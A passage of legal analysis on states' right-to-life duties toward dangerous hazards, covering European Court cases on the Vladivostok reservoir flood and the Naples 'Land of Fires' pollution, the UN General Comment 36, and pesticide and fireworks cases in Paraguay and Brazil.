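The Pionerskoye reservoir, built in 1936, supplies drinking water to Vladivostok, which gets heavy rain and typhoons in late summer. If the reservoir gets too full, the state-owned company that runs it has to release water into the Pionerskaya river to protect the dam. In June 1999 the head of the company warned the city that rubbish, trees and bushes were clogging the river, and that a sudden release could flood an area where more than 5,000 people lived. The city's emergency commission agreed in September, noting that the subject came up every year and that nobody had acted. It ordered officials to clear and deepen the river, inform the public and restore the early warning system.

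That autumn workers removed thirty old cars and some household waste. But in July 2001 city inspectors found more car bodies and rubbish in the river, and noticed that householders had piled earth into the water to enlarge their plots. On 27 July the commission again told the city to check the warning system.

Eleven days later, between 236 and 276 millimetres of rain fell around the reservoir in twelve hours. Forecasters had warned of 100 to 120 millimetres. The company was releasing 12 cubic metres of water a second at nine in the morning and 167 by noon. Several people said that the water filled their homes within about twenty minutes. In the applicants' homes it reached between 1.2 and 1.8 metres. The government admitted that the reservoir still had no working alarm.

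None of the six applicants in Kolyadenko was injured or lost a relative, and Russia argued that Article 2 did not apply. The Court held that Article 2 also covers people who survive a clear risk to their lives. It rejected the Article 2 complaints of three applicants because they were away from home during the flood, and accepted those of a disabled woman of 63, a woman of 55 who could not swim, and a mother who had waded through breast-deep water with her 21-month-old son.

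### What the reservoir changed

The Court accepted that the rain was exceptional and that the company had to release the water that day because the dam might otherwise have broken, but neither fact excused Russia. The Court said in paragraph 164 of *Kolyadenko* that running a reservoir of this size "undoubtedly" counts as a dangerous industrial activity, particularly in a region of typhoons. Whatever the weather, the authorities should have foreseen that they might need to release water urgently, and the effects this would have downstream.

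The authorities in *Kolyadenko* therefore had to "assess all the potential risks inherent in the operation of the reservoir" and take practical measures to protect anyone those risks might endanger. This goes further than *Budayeva*, where the duty depended on a natural hazard already being clearly identifiable. A state that permits a dangerous installation has to look for the risks itself. The Court repeated most of what it had said in *Budayeva* about the margin of appreciation, but left out the sentence that gives states more discretion over weather events.

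The planning system was also at fault. The reservoir's operating instructions ruled out building downstream unless the authorities first protected the area from floods, but no planning law put this into effect. Experts had tried to map the flood zones in the 1990s, but the responsible authority never registered their study, so it had no legal force. Russian investigators concluded that the houses beside the river were lawful because no valid restriction existed. The Court instead treated the lack of restrictions as a failing by Russia, so a government can't defend itself by saying it never turned a known safety requirement into law.

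The Court found that clearing the river and restoring the alarm would not have been an impossible or disproportionate burden, since the authorities' own emergency commission had told them to do both. This is a fair way to judge what a government could manage, although it may disadvantage officials who conscientiously record what needs doing compared with those who don't. The duty to assess risks partly corrects for this, because a government that never studied a danger would also be at fault for that.

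The reasoning is weakest on causation. The commission had ordered that the river be able to carry at least 30 to 40 cubic metres a second. That was less than a quarter of what the company released at the peak of the flood and a tenth of what the reservoir could discharge. Russia argued that full compliance with the order would not have prevented the flood or even reduced its effects. The Court said only that the figure "remains unclear". It relied on an expert report, which found that debris and unauthorised structures had contributed considerably to the height of the water, and that bridges and pipelines had raised it by up to 1.5 metres in some places. The Court considered it enough that a clear river would have mitigated the flood. An alarm would also have given people time to leave, however high the water rose.

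The Court found that Russia had no clear framework for assessing the reservoir's risks, no coherent supervision and too little coordination between its authorities. Nobody could say for certain which of them was responsible for the river. The danger still appeared to exist when the Court ruled, more than ten years after the flood.

The criminal investigation failed in a different way from the one at Tyrnauz. Investigators began with the head of the water company, apparently the man who had written the warning in 1999. Experts confirmed that his staff had acted correctly and blamed the flood on the state of the river. Prosecutors then opened a second case, but it concerned the allocation of building plots, not the failure to maintain the river. Its investigators listed a series of failings by the city and the region but closed the case for lack of evidence of a crime. The Court found a breach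 of the procedural duty.

All six applicants won on the damage to their homes and possessions, including the three who had been out. The Court returned to its approach in *Öneryıldız* and required the same practical measures to protect property as to protect life. The state had paid one applicant about €350 and the others about €25 each. Some national courts may not go as far as this ruling. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012) called it "far from clear" that similar flood victims in England would receive compensation.

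### Natural and man-made hazards

| | Tyrnauz (*Budayeva*) | Vladivostok (*Kolyadenko*) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Recurring mudslides above a town with a broken dam | Exceptional rain, and a release from a reservoir into an obstructed river |
| Warning | Four warnings in the eleven months before the disaster | Repeated warnings from at least June 1999 |
| Control over the source | None over the mud, some over its path | Control over the reservoir, the river and building beside it, but not over the rain |
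| Cost of prevention | About €4,000 for observers; rebuilding the dam seemed unfeasible | Clearing the river and restoring an alarm, as the city had already ordered |
| Outcome | Breach of Article 2, but not of property rights | Breach of Article 2 for the three people at home, and of property rights for all six |

Both disasters had human as well as natural causes, which makes the Court's distinction between the two kinds of hazard questionable. *A landslide on a mudslide?* (Lauta and Rytter, 2016) tests the distinction against contemporary disaster theory and proposes replacing it with an "all hazards" approach to Article 2. The UN human rights office made a similar point in a message quoted by Brookings (2016), saying that whether a natural hazard becomes a disaster depends on people's exposure, vulnerability and resilience, all of which governments can influence.

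The facts of the Tyrnauz disaster support this criticism. Planners had developed the town in the path of the mud, and a geographer warned in August 1999 that a collapsing dam can make a mudslide ten times more destructive than it would naturally be. The Court could reasonably have treated the disaster as partly an engineering failure.

In the Vladivostok case, the difficulty is the opposite, because the man-made reservoir may have reduced the flood. Russia claimed that without it, up to 440 cubic metres of rainwater a second would have reached the river's mouth, far more than the company released. The Court recorded this figure but did not address it in its reasoning. Even if correct, the figure is not decisive, because the experts also found that the released water had come down as a wave, which made it more destructive. Still, whether a disaster counts as natural can depend on which causes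 the judges choose to examine.

Some lawyers already read the cases as setting a single rule. Haenni Dale and Kälin (2008), in *Disaster risk mitigation*, conclude from the Court's judgments that a state violates the right to life if it fails to take feasible measures that would have prevented or mitigated a foreseeable disaster, whether natural or man-made. Seminara (2017), in *Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights*, also discusses the two kinds of risk together. The single rule summarizes the results well, but it omits the wider discretion that the Court said states should have over natural hazards.

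There is a reasonable case for that extra discretion. Xenos bases a state's responsibility for industry on its power to regulate every activity within its jurisdiction. A government can refuse to license a reservoir, limit how much water it holds or close it down, but it can only reduce the effects of a mudslide. A country with many unstable valleys also has to decide which to protect first, and judges in Strasbourg are badly placed to make that decision. If they had to apply one standard to both industry and natural hazards, they might make it more lenient so that poor mountain regions could meet it, and industry would benefit too.

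However, this argument justifies a distinction based on control, and a hazard's origin is only a rough guide to whether anyone can control it. People may create something they cannot make safe, which is one of the fears about advanced AI, and a government can often warn people about a natural hazard as easily as about an industrial one. The Court's doctrine already contains a better test, since it ties the extent of the duty to how far the authorities can mitigate the risk. Under that test, a state would have wide discretion over whether to rebuild an expensive dam but very little over whether to pay for a few observers.

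The wider margin may matter less than the Court's language suggests. Russia still lost over the deaths at Tyrnauz, and the property claim there might have failed on causation alone. The margin would matter more if a government had studied a costly defence against a natural hazard and rejected it for stated reasons, and the hazard later killed people. Russia had made no such decision about Tyrnauz, so the Court did not have to say how closely it would examine one.

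## Toxic waste near Naples: Cannavacciuolo v. Italy

From at least the late 1980s, criminal gangs, companies and ordinary residents dumped, buried and burned waste on land around Naples. The disasters at Istanbul, Tyrnauz and Vladivostok each happened within a day or so, and the cause of the damage was obvious, but this danger built up over decades, and nobody could say for certain whom it had killed. On 30 January 2025, in *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Italy had violated Article 2 by failing to deal with the pollution properly. Commentators regard this as the first judgment to apply the right to life to pollution on such a scale. The Court had decided most of its earlier pollution cases under Article 8, and the Italian government asked it to do the same here.

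### The Land of Fires

Italians call the area *Terra dei Fuochi*, the Land of Fires, a name that first appeared in a 2003 report by the environmental association Legambiente. Between 2013 and 2015, ministers listed ninety municipalities in the provinces of Naples and Caserta as affected. About 2.9 million people live in them, roughly half the population of the Campania region.

Much of the hazardous waste came from factories in northern Italy, which saved money by using illegal traffickers. The traffickers took it to storage sites near Caserta, relabelled it as harmless, and tipped it into quarries, waterways and pits on farmland. Farmers kept growing crops over some of the pits. Other waste ended up in compost. An informer said that criminals used the construction of a highway from Caserta to the coast in 1988 to fill about 240 hectares of excavated land with hazardous waste, sometimes digging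 down to the groundwater.

People also burned waste in the open, including large numbers of car tyres, and the fires released dioxins and other poisons. At one site in Acerra in 2006, the dioxin level was 100,000 times the legal limit. Legambiente estimated that offenders had illegally disposed of ten million tonnes of waste in Campania over 23 years. The authorities did not always know what to do with the sites they found. A prosecutor told a parliamentary commission in 2004 that four years earlier his office had seized a tip containing buried barrels of toxic waste. The officials responsible for decontamination replied that they did not know where in Italy to put such waste, and nothing further happened.

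### What the authorities knew

In March 1996 a parliamentary commission of inquiry reported that the authorities had known about the illegal dumping since at least 1988 but had no plan to supervise or clean up the area. It also cited a local health authority's finding that cancer death rates had doubled in thirty-five municipalities. In October 1997 the informer, who had belonged to one of the criminal organisations, described the burials to a second commission and said that the police had possessed evidence of them since 1993. His statements remained a state secret for sixteen years.

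In 1998 the second commission called Campania "the dustbin of Italy" and urged researchers to find out whether the waste was causing a rise in cancers around Caserta. The main studies in the Court's file began to appear only in 2004. The World Health Organization and several Italian public bodies published a two-stage study in 2005 and 2007. They found the highest rates of cancer deaths and birth defects in the places with the most illegal dumping and burning. The researchers believed exposure to the waste played a significant part but said infections and smoking might have contributed too.

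The United States Navy, which has personnel in the area, took precautions while the research was still incomplete. In July 2008 it advised those living off base to use bottled water for drinking, cooking and brushing their teeth. In 2011 its health experts recommended keeping this advice in place indefinitely and encouraging families to rent homes above the ground floor because of gases rising from the soil. Italian regulators could give these experts little information about the contamination. The judges mentioned the Navy's precautions when they considered whether Italy had a duty to act. The comparison reflects poorly on Italy, because the Navy had done more to protect its own people with less information and no power over the land.

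Italy's first general measure against the problem was a decree-law of December 2013, which ordered the mapping of contaminated farmland.

### A risk that is real and imminent

Article 2 applies to a dangerous activity only if the activity creates a "real and imminent" risk to life. In paragraph 377, the European Court of Human Rights took its definition of such a risk from *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), a climate case. The threat must be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and close to the person in both place and time. The Court added that a general rule may be impossible because whether a risk qualifies depends on the circumstances of each case.

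The risk in Campania was serious. The government did not appear to dispute that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life, and the Court thought that unregulated dumping and burning of hazardous waste was inherently dangerous. To decide whether officials could ascertain the risk, the Court relied on the investigations of the early 1990s and the reports of rising cancer rates from 1996. The early studies did not establish a definite link between the waste and particular diseases, but they raised "credible *prima facie* concerns" about life-threatening effects and urged further research as a priority. The Court evidently did not require the science to have been settled at the time.

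Imminence was harder to establish, because a cancer may take many years to develop. The Court found the risk imminent because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in municipalities the state itself had listed as affected, where the pollution had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades". On this reasoning, exposure to the danger must be close in time, but death may be many years away. This considerably extends a test that originated in a case about a man stalking a family, though the Court had already treated a gap of almost two years as compatible with an immediate risk in *Öneryıldız*. The reasoning does not establish that a danger nobody has yet been exposed to would qualify, because the residents were already breathing the smoke and living on the contaminated land.

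### Precaution and the missing proof of illness

Italy argued that the applicants were not victims unless clear scientific evidence showed that the pollution had caused their illnesses. It said that cancer has many causes and that nobody could rule out the others. The Court rejected this argument. Once it was satisfied that the applicants had been exposed to the risk, it did not require them to link a particular substance to a particular disease. Mario Cannavacciuolo had documents showing dioxin contamination in 2007, but the annex to the judgment lists no illness for him. Another successful applicant had leukaemia, and two had respiratory problems.

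The Court said in paragraph 391 that it was following "a precautionary approach", and cited *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). In that case, a father and son lived near a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare that used sodium cyanide. In January 2000 a dam broke and released contaminated water into nearby rivers. The son had asthma, and the family could not prove that cyanide had made it worse. The Court still found a violation of Article 8, because the plant posed a serious risk to their health and well-being and the authorities had not properly assessed it. The Court relied on the precautionary principle, which says that states should not delay effective and proportionate measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court applied that reasoning to Article 2, where a violation is a graver finding.

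The Court's main argument for doing so is that one of the most important parts of the duty to protect life is the duty to investigate a risk and assess how serious it is. If scientific uncertainty removed the duty to protect life, a government that had neglected to investigate could rely on the resulting lack of knowledge to deny that it ever had to act. The Court referred to *Kurt v. Austria*, a domestic violence case, because the police there also had to assess the danger before anyone could be sure of it. The argument is persuasive. It does not depend on environmental law, and it would apply to many other hazards about which only the state can gather the evidence.

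The result is hard to reconcile with *L.C.B.*, the nuclear test case, in which the lack of an established causal link helped to excuse British officials. The Court cited *L.C.B.* several times in *Cannavacciuolo* but did not discuss the difference. The facts can explain it, since the measurements from Christmas Island had been reassuring, whereas investigators in Campania kept finding toxic waste where people lived. But the Court has also become less demanding about proof, and a lawyer relying on *L.C.B.* today would have to address that change.

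The precaution in *Cannavacciuolo* is nonetheless narrower than some of the interveners wanted. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, argued that states should err on the side of caution even if the existence of a risk is uncertain. The Court said only that uncertainty about "the precise effects" of the pollution on a particular applicant could not remove the duty, and it first noted that the general risk had long been known. Nobody seriously doubted that the waste was there or that its ingredients could kill. The uncertainty was about how much of the extra illness came from the waste, and whether any one resident would fall ill or already had.

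If experts dispute whether a danger exists, as some do with catastrophic AI risk, a government could therefore distinguish the case. Its opponents would have a stronger argument under the duty to investigate, because the Court treated credible concerns as a reason to find out more and held that a duty existed without waiting for the results. But that argument is also limited, because the concerns in Campania arose from an activity that everyone agreed was dangerous.

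### What Italy had failed to do

The Court accepted that Italy had wide discretion over its choice of measures, particularly because the problem was so complex. Pollution came from many sources, mostly on private land, and reached people through air, soil and water. But the Court could still consider whether the authorities had been diligent. Given how serious the threat was, it expected a "systematic, coordinated, and comprehensive response" and gave great weight to whether that response came in time.

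According to paragraph 395, the authorities first had to find out which areas were polluted, with what, and how badly. The Court found little evidence of a systematic attempt to do this before the decree-law of 2013, almost two decades after the first parliamentary report. The decree-law covered only farmland and irrigation water. Officials tested 240 hectares of the land they presumed most dangerous, but had still not begun testing some other plots in 2021. A law called for rules on assessing contaminated farmland in 2006, but the government adopted them only in 2019. By then, only seven municipalities had set up the registers of dumping and burning sites that a regional law required.

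Work on health was also late. The Court credited the state with organising cancer screening and bringing the whole population of Campania under epidemiological surveillance by 2018. But officials did nothing to carry out the health provisions of a 2014 law until June 2016, when a special commissioner had to order them into effect. Clean-up was even slower. According to a regional report of March 2019, decontamination was complete at only 3% of the sites that needed it, and at about 70% nobody had started the procedure. These figures cover all of Campania, not just the Land of Fires.

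The authorities also had to stop people from adding to the pollution. Until 2001, Italian law treated nearly all environmental crimes as minor offences, which carried light penalties and could be prosecuted only for a short time. Parliament made the illegal burning of waste a specific crime in 2013 and introduced a fuller set of environmental crimes in 2015. The government told the Court that it had prosecuted offenders rigorously and gave seven sets of proceedings as examples, none of them for illegal burning or under the 2015 law. One ended because the time limit had passed. The Court accepted that a few of the others had led to serious convictions, but did not think so small a number could show that the state had done what was necessary to protect residents.

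Finally, the state had to tell people about the danger. Some health studies and results of the farmland tests were public, but the Court said this was not enough for a problem this large. The authorities should have had an accessible strategy for telling residents about the risks and what officials were doing about them. The judges were particularly struck by the secrecy around the informer's evidence. They accepted that a state may have good reasons to keep some information secret, but not to keep all of it secret for so long.

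The Court assessed the quality of the state's effort as a whole. There was no single cheap remedy like the gas-extraction system in *Öneryıldız* or the mountain observers in *Budayeva*, and the Court did not identify any measure that would have prevented a particular illness or estimate how many cancers an earlier response would have avoided. It also placed much of the burden of proof on the government, finding a violation because Italy had "not established" that it had acted with the necessary diligence. The government had submitted one regional note with forty-seven annexes, some of them undated or untitled, and the judges repeatedly said that they could not tell from its documents what had happened. A state with a real programme and good records would be in a much stronger position, even if people still fell ill.

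The Court did not rule separately on whether Italy's criminal law was adequate to punish the polluters, or on Cannavacciuolo's own complaint under the procedural duty. The judgment therefore leaves the *Öneryıldız* rule on prosecuting negligent officials unchanged.

### Who was turned away

The Court found that Italy had violated the right to life of only seven applicants, all of whom were alive and complaining about their own exposure. None of the families who complained about a relative's death succeeded, so the Court found a violation without ruling on any death.

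Most of the bereaved families filed their complaints too late. The Court decided that by the end of 2013, after the informer's statements were released and the first list of municipalities was published, people should have known that they or their relatives had been at risk. Those whose relatives had already died had six months to file, until 30 June 2014. The parents of two children who had died of cancer at age eight did not file until that November. The deadline did not apply to people who still lived in the area, because the danger to them was continuing.

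The Court rejected nine applicants' complaints because they or their relatives had not lived in any of the ninety listed municipalities. One complaint concerned a man from Casavatore, which is not on the list although listed municipalities surround it. The applicants pointed out that smoke and groundwater do not stop at municipal boundaries, and a Senate committee had said that the authorities based the list on presumptions. The Court acknowledged this but said that it lacked enough evidence that these people lived in polluted areas, and that the national authorities were better placed to decide which areas were affected.

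This is the least satisfactory part of the judgment, because the Court let Italy benefit from its own failure to investigate which areas were polluted, after refusing to let it do so on the question of illness. If the state had tested the air and soil properly, the residents of Casavatore might have had the evidence they needed. Under this approach, a government could reduce the number of people able to complain by drawing its official map narrowly.

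The Court also rejected the applications of five local associations, by six votes to one, according to a press release from the European Court of Human Rights (2025). The associations had campaigned against the dumping for years and joined criminal cases against the polluters. The Court called their role as public watchdogs vital, but it held that only the life or health of a human being can be endangered, and that the associations' members could have applied in their own names. It had let an association sue on behalf of others in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but it said this exception applied only to climate change.

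Judge Frédéric Krenc voted with the majority because existing case-law required it, but he confessed to "a certain bewilderment". He doubted that climate change and other environmental harm are different enough to justify opposite rules. Large-scale pollution also spreads unpredictably and may burden future generations with cleanup costs. He asked whether it was reasonable to expect hundreds of thousands of people to apply individually when an association had already represented them in the national courts. Judge Georgios Serghides, who dissented, thought the *KlimaSeniorinnen* exception should have covered these associations because toxic waste builds up in the food chain and in breast milk, crosses borders, and needs action from the whole of society.

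A fair answer to both judges is that associations fill a gap in climate cases, where the Court has made it very hard for individuals to complain, whereas individuals in Campania could complain without proving that they were ill. Krenc acknowledged this. But the judges' criticism is stronger in practice than in principle, because many of the individuals lost over when they applied or where they lived.

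### The pilot judgment and Italy's response

When many complaints arise from the same failure by a state, the Court can issue a pilot judgment, in which it uses one case to identify the underlying problem and indicate what the state must do about it. The procedure dates from 2004 and is meant to get a remedy to everyone affected more quickly and spare the Court from deciding thousands of similar cases. *Cannavacciuolo* was the first pilot judgment in an environmental case. Another 36 applications, from about 4,700 applicants, were waiting.

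Italy denied that there was a structural problem. One group of applicants asked for a pilot judgment, but another thought it unnecessary because decontamination was so technically complex. The Court went ahead, and told Italy to do three things:

- adopt a comprehensive strategy for finding and cleaning up polluted land, studying the effects on health and preventing further dumping, with timetables, resources and a clear division of responsibilities;
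- set up an independent body to monitor progress, including people with no connection to the state;
- create a single public website with all the relevant information.

Italy has until 30 April 2027, two years after the judgment became final, to carry out these measures. The Court put new complaints on hold in the meantime. It also postponed its decision on compensation for the applicants' suffering, which it said may well depend on how the Committee of Ministers assesses Italy's response, so a poor response could cost the government money. The measures are mainly organisational, however. The Court called decontamination urgent but set no target for how much land Italy must clean, and the government could probably comply with much of the judgment while leaving a great deal of the waste in the ground.

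Italy has since moved faster. The government adopted urgent measures on 8 August 2025, according to Commissario bonifica discariche, the website of the government's commissioner for cleaning up landfill sites. Legislation that year created new waste offences and increased the penalties for trafficking and burning waste, according to *Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe*, an article by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre on the Committee's March 2026 meeting.

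At the March meeting the Committee examined Italy's response in detail for the first time. The Council of Europe's *‘Terra dei Fuochi’ pollution case* reports that the Committee welcomed a new comprehensive strategy and the appointment of a special commissioner, General Giuseppe Vadalà, to coordinate the work. It was less satisfied with the monitoring, which Italy had assigned to its national environmental research institute, and said that people independent of the state should take part. The public website was still unfinished, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that illegal dumping and burning were continuing. Italy has to report again by 15 December 2026, and the Committee will return to the case in March 2027, a few weeks before the two years run out.

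## The UN Committee's General Comment 36 and three private hazards

The judgments about Istanbul, Tyrnauz, Vladivostok and Naples bind only the European states that lost them. Article 6 of the Covenant, which has far more parties than the Convention, also provides that the right to life "shall be protected by law". The fullest explanation of those words is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in autumn 2018 to replace two short comments from the 1980s. Much of it concerns the death penalty and the use of force, but several paragraphs matter for dangerous industries. Over the next five years, the Committee and two regional courts ruled against Paraguay, Brazil and Côte d'Ivoire for failing to police private businesses.

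### Duties to legislate and supervise

Under paragraph 7, states must protect people against "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life". A state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. For this second point, the Committee cited cases about people who had survived violence by state forces or by armed groups working with them. It first applied the point to an industrial hazard the following year, in the Paraguayan case.

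Paragraph 18 contains the framework duty, which requires a state to adopt any appropriate laws or other measures to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private persons and companies. Paragraph 21 sets a due diligence standard for these measures, under which a state must take reasonable steps that do not impose disproportionate burdens on the state itself. The Committee lists private transport companies, hospitals and security firms as examples of businesses that can cause deaths. It says that protection against them must include "continuous supervision", so checking a company only when licensing it would not be enough.

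Paragraph 26 lists industrial accidents, along with gun violence, hunger and disease, among the general conditions in society that may threaten life. The Committee cites paragraph 71 of *Öneryıldız* as its authority for including industrial accidents. It adds that states should, when necessary, have plans for natural and man-made disasters, such as radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". The language is softer than in paragraph 18, since states "should" address general conditions but "must" have a legal framework. A government could fairly claim more freedom over road safety in general than over one dangerous factory, because a threat from a particular company also comes under paragraph 21.

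Under paragraph 62, which concerns the environment, states should set environmental standards, assess the likely effects of activities, consult other states and give people access to information about hazards. They should also pay "due regard to the precautionary approach", for which the Committee cites the Rio Declaration of 1992. The paragraph does not rule out precaution against other dangers, but a government could object that it had accepted this approach only in environmental law.

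The Committee came closest to AI in paragraph 65, on weapons. A state that studies, develops or buys a weapon must always consider its impact on the right to life. In the Committee's view, states should not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, unless it has been established that their use would comply with Article 6 and other international law. A complainant normally has to show that a threat was foreseeable, but here the state must establish that the weapon is lawful before it enters service. The rule would not cover a general-purpose AI model that a company sells for office work, even if somebody could misuse the model to kill. Paragraph 66 may be more relevant to that danger, because it requires states to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state groups.

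### Foreseeable or imminent

Under the Convention, a state must take protective measures against a danger that is real and imminent. The Court found such a danger near Naples because residents were already living with the pollution. Under General Comment 36, the duty to protect does not require the danger to be imminent. Suppose engineers report that a dam has a 2% chance of failing in any one year. Its chance of failing within twenty years is about one in three. A government would struggle to deny that this danger is foreseeable, even if it could argue that the failure is not imminent.

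The difference is smaller in practice than this example implies. In *Öneryıldız* the Court treated an explosion almost two years away as an immediate risk, and it might well treat a known defect in a dam the same way. The two tests differ most over dangers to which nobody is yet exposed, such as a chemical plant that is planned but not yet built. The Committee's wording applies much more readily to the threat from such a plant.

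The Committee did not say how probable a threat must be before a state should reasonably foresee it. It also gave states no express margin of appreciation, so their discretion depends mostly on the rule against disproportionate burdens. The Committee took that rule from a 2006 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about the Sawhoyamaxa, an indigenous community in Paraguay. Under the same passage of the judgment, the duty arises only if the authorities knew or should have known of an immediate and certain risk. The Committee left out this condition, but a government could argue that it still applies alongside the rule. In its climate decisions in *Teitiota* and *Billy*, the Committee was more cautious about distant threats than the wording of General Comment 36 suggests.

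### People in other countries

Under paragraph 22, a state must take measures to ensure that activities within its territory are consistent with Article 6 if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people outside it. This expressly includes the activities of companies based in the territory. Paragraph 63 defines jurisdiction as power or effective control over a person's enjoyment of the right to life. It covers people abroad if the state's "military or other activities" directly and foreseeably affect their right to life.

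Together, these paragraphs could require a government to protect foreigners from a company it regulates, even if it has no control over the place where they live. The Strasbourg Court's mainly territorial approach to jurisdiction is much narrower. The Committee had little precedent for its position, and its main authority on companies was *Yassin v. Canada* (2017). In that case, Palestinian villagers complained about Canadian-registered companies building homes in an Israeli settlement. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have duties over what its companies do abroad, but it declared the complaint inadmissible because the villagers had not shown a close enough link between Canada's obligations and the harm to them.

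### What governments objected to

The Committee published a draft of the comment in 2017 and invited responses. The United States replied that the Committee's interpretations do not bind the parties and that the draft went beyond the text of the Covenant. It also repeated its long-standing position that the Covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Other governments, including Australia and Canada, also objected to how far the draft extended states' duties beyond their own territory.

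The American position follows the literal wording of Article 2(1), in which each state undertakes to ensure rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Committee treats these two conditions as alternatives. The International Court of Justice gave that reading some support in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, which held that the Covenant also applies to what a state does in exercising its jurisdiction outside its territory. But that case was about an occupying army, which controls the people it governs far more closely than a government controls a private company's foreign customers.

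Canada also disagreed with the Committee about how much the right to life requires at home. In 2018 the Committee found that Canada had violated the right to life of Nell Toussaint, a seriously ill migrant without legal status, by refusing her publicly funded health care. Canada rejected that finding, but the Committee still cited her case in General Comment 36 as authority for including health care among the measures that states may have to take.

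These objections have some legal weight. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a statement by a treaty committee may lead the parties to agree on what their treaty means, but that a party's silence should not be presumed to mean it agrees. The governments' objections make it harder to claim that the parties have reached such an agreement. The comment's force therefore depends on how persuasive its reasoning is and on the "great weight" that international judges have given to the Committee's views.

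The Committee replies that it was restating duties already in the treaty. In paragraph 21, it derives the duty to take protective measures from the promise in Article 2(1) to "ensure" rights and the requirement in Article 6 that the law protect life. This is persuasive for the central duty to regulate dangerous activities, because a state cannot ensure a right merely by refraining from violating it, and the Strasbourg judges had reached the same result from almost identical words. The reply is weaker for general social conditions and for people abroad, where the Covenant's text offers less support. But a complaint that a government left its own residents exposed to a dangerous industry would not depend on the most disputed paragraphs.

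### Pesticides in Paraguay

The Committee applied the comment to a private industry within nine months of adopting it, in *Norma Portillo Cáceres and others v Paraguay* (2019). The case concerned Colonia Yerutí, a farming settlement that Paraguay's government established on state-owned land in 1991 and that had about 400 residents in 2011. From around 2005, agricultural businesses grew genetically modified soybeans on former cattle ranches around the settlement and sprayed the crops with pesticides from tractors and light aircraft. According to the decision, the growers planted right up to the complainants' homes and rinsed out their chemical tanks in the streams. Paraguayan law required a 100-metre buffer zone around settlements and watercourses, and a thick hedge along inhabited roads.

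Residents suffered from nausea, headaches and skin lesions in the planting season. Every year they complained to ministries, the pesticide regulator and the local prosecutor, but never received a reply. On 3 January 2011 Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a 26-year-old farmer, began vomiting. He died three days later on the way to a hospital more than four hours away. Over the next week or so, 22 other residents went into hospital with similar symptoms. Officials tested the well at his family's home and found aldrin and lindane, two pesticides that Paraguay had banned in 1993. They also found that two large soybean producers next to the family's farms had no buffer zone, environmental permit or technical adviser.

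The residents asked a Paraguayan court for a writ of amparo, a remedy for violations of constitutional rights. The environment ministry admitted that it had not supervised the growers properly and blamed a lack of money and staff. In April 2011 the court held that the state had failed in its duty to protect the residents, and ordered the ministry and the pesticide regulator to carry out their duties, including enforcing the buffer zones. According to the residents, neither took any steps to comply and the spraying continued.

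The criminal case was no more effective. Prosecutors charged seven small growers who lived in the settlement but none of the owners or managers of the two large farms. The growers answered, plausibly, that their plots were too small for the chemicals to have reached the family's farms. Prosecutors and other officials asked four times for an autopsy on Portillo Cáceres, but nobody performed one.

Paraguay argued before the Committee that the Covenant contains no environmental rights. It said that the residents' blood and urine had been normal and that fever was not a usual symptom of lindane poisoning. It also called a failure of supervision "unlikely" because the country had environmental laws and agencies that could impose penalties. This last argument was weak because one of those agencies had already admitted the failure.

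The Committee found a violation of the right to life of both Portillo Cáceres and the surviving complainants. It held that spraying on this scale was a reasonably foreseeable threat to their lives, because it had contaminated their water, crops and animals. Various authorities had known about the spraying and its effects for at least five years and had done nothing. The Committee cited *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* to show that serious environmental harm can violate the right to life. It also found violations of the rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy.

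Nobody had proved that pesticides killed Portillo Cáceres, but the Committee placed much of the burden of proof on Paraguay, the only party that could have obtained the most important evidence. Paraguay had not carried out the autopsy, never produced the test results it relied on and offered no other explanation for the illnesses. Shifting the burden is fair to families who cannot order an autopsy themselves. However, it is unclear how much proof the Committee would require from complainants if a government had investigated competently without establishing the cause of death.

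Paraguay had to investigate properly, punish everyone responsible, compensate the complainants and prevent similar violations. The Committee gave it 180 days to report on its progress. It did not specify how Paraguay should prevent further poisoning, although the local court had already identified the obvious step of enforcing the buffer zones. EJIL: Talk!'s *Human Rights and the Environment*, a commentary on an international law blog, describes this as the first time the Committee considered whether states must protect individuals from environmental degradation. Le Moli (2020) sees the decision as consolidating the regional bodies' case-law. Both descriptions are accurate, since the question was new to the Committee but the ideas it applied came largely from elsewhere.

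### The fireworks factory at Santo Antônio de Jesus

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applies the American Convention on Human Rights, which Brazil has joined and the United States has not. Its 2020 judgment on a fireworks factory concerns the most obvious of the three hazards, a workplace full of explosives. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2020), Santo Antônio de Jesus produces the second-most fireworks of any Brazilian city. People often made them in clandestine sheds without basic safety precautions. In 1998, about 2,000 women there worked in the trade, and children made up 30% to 40% of the workforce. Some mothers brought their children because they had nobody to leave them with and could produce more with their help.

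On 11 December 1998 an explosion struck a fireworks factory known locally as "Vardo dos Fogos". The Inter-American Court checked the lists of victims and counted 60 dead and six survivors. Other accounts, including Justiça Global's *Inter-American Court condemns Brazil for deaths at a Fireworks Factory in Bahia* (2020), give 64 deaths. Most of the dead were women and children.

The authorities had good reason to know of the danger. Brazilian law required the state to inspect fireworks production, as Justiça Global points out, and this was not the first such explosion in the city. The army ministry and the municipality had issued permits to the factory, so officials also knew that it existed. Yet they had taken no steps to inspect it before the explosion, according to Teixeira's (2020) report on the judgment for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Unlike in Istanbul, where experts had warned about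 the tip, no expert had warned officials about this factory. But the state regulated fireworks production because it is explosive, so it could not very well claim that it needed an expert report to know of the danger.

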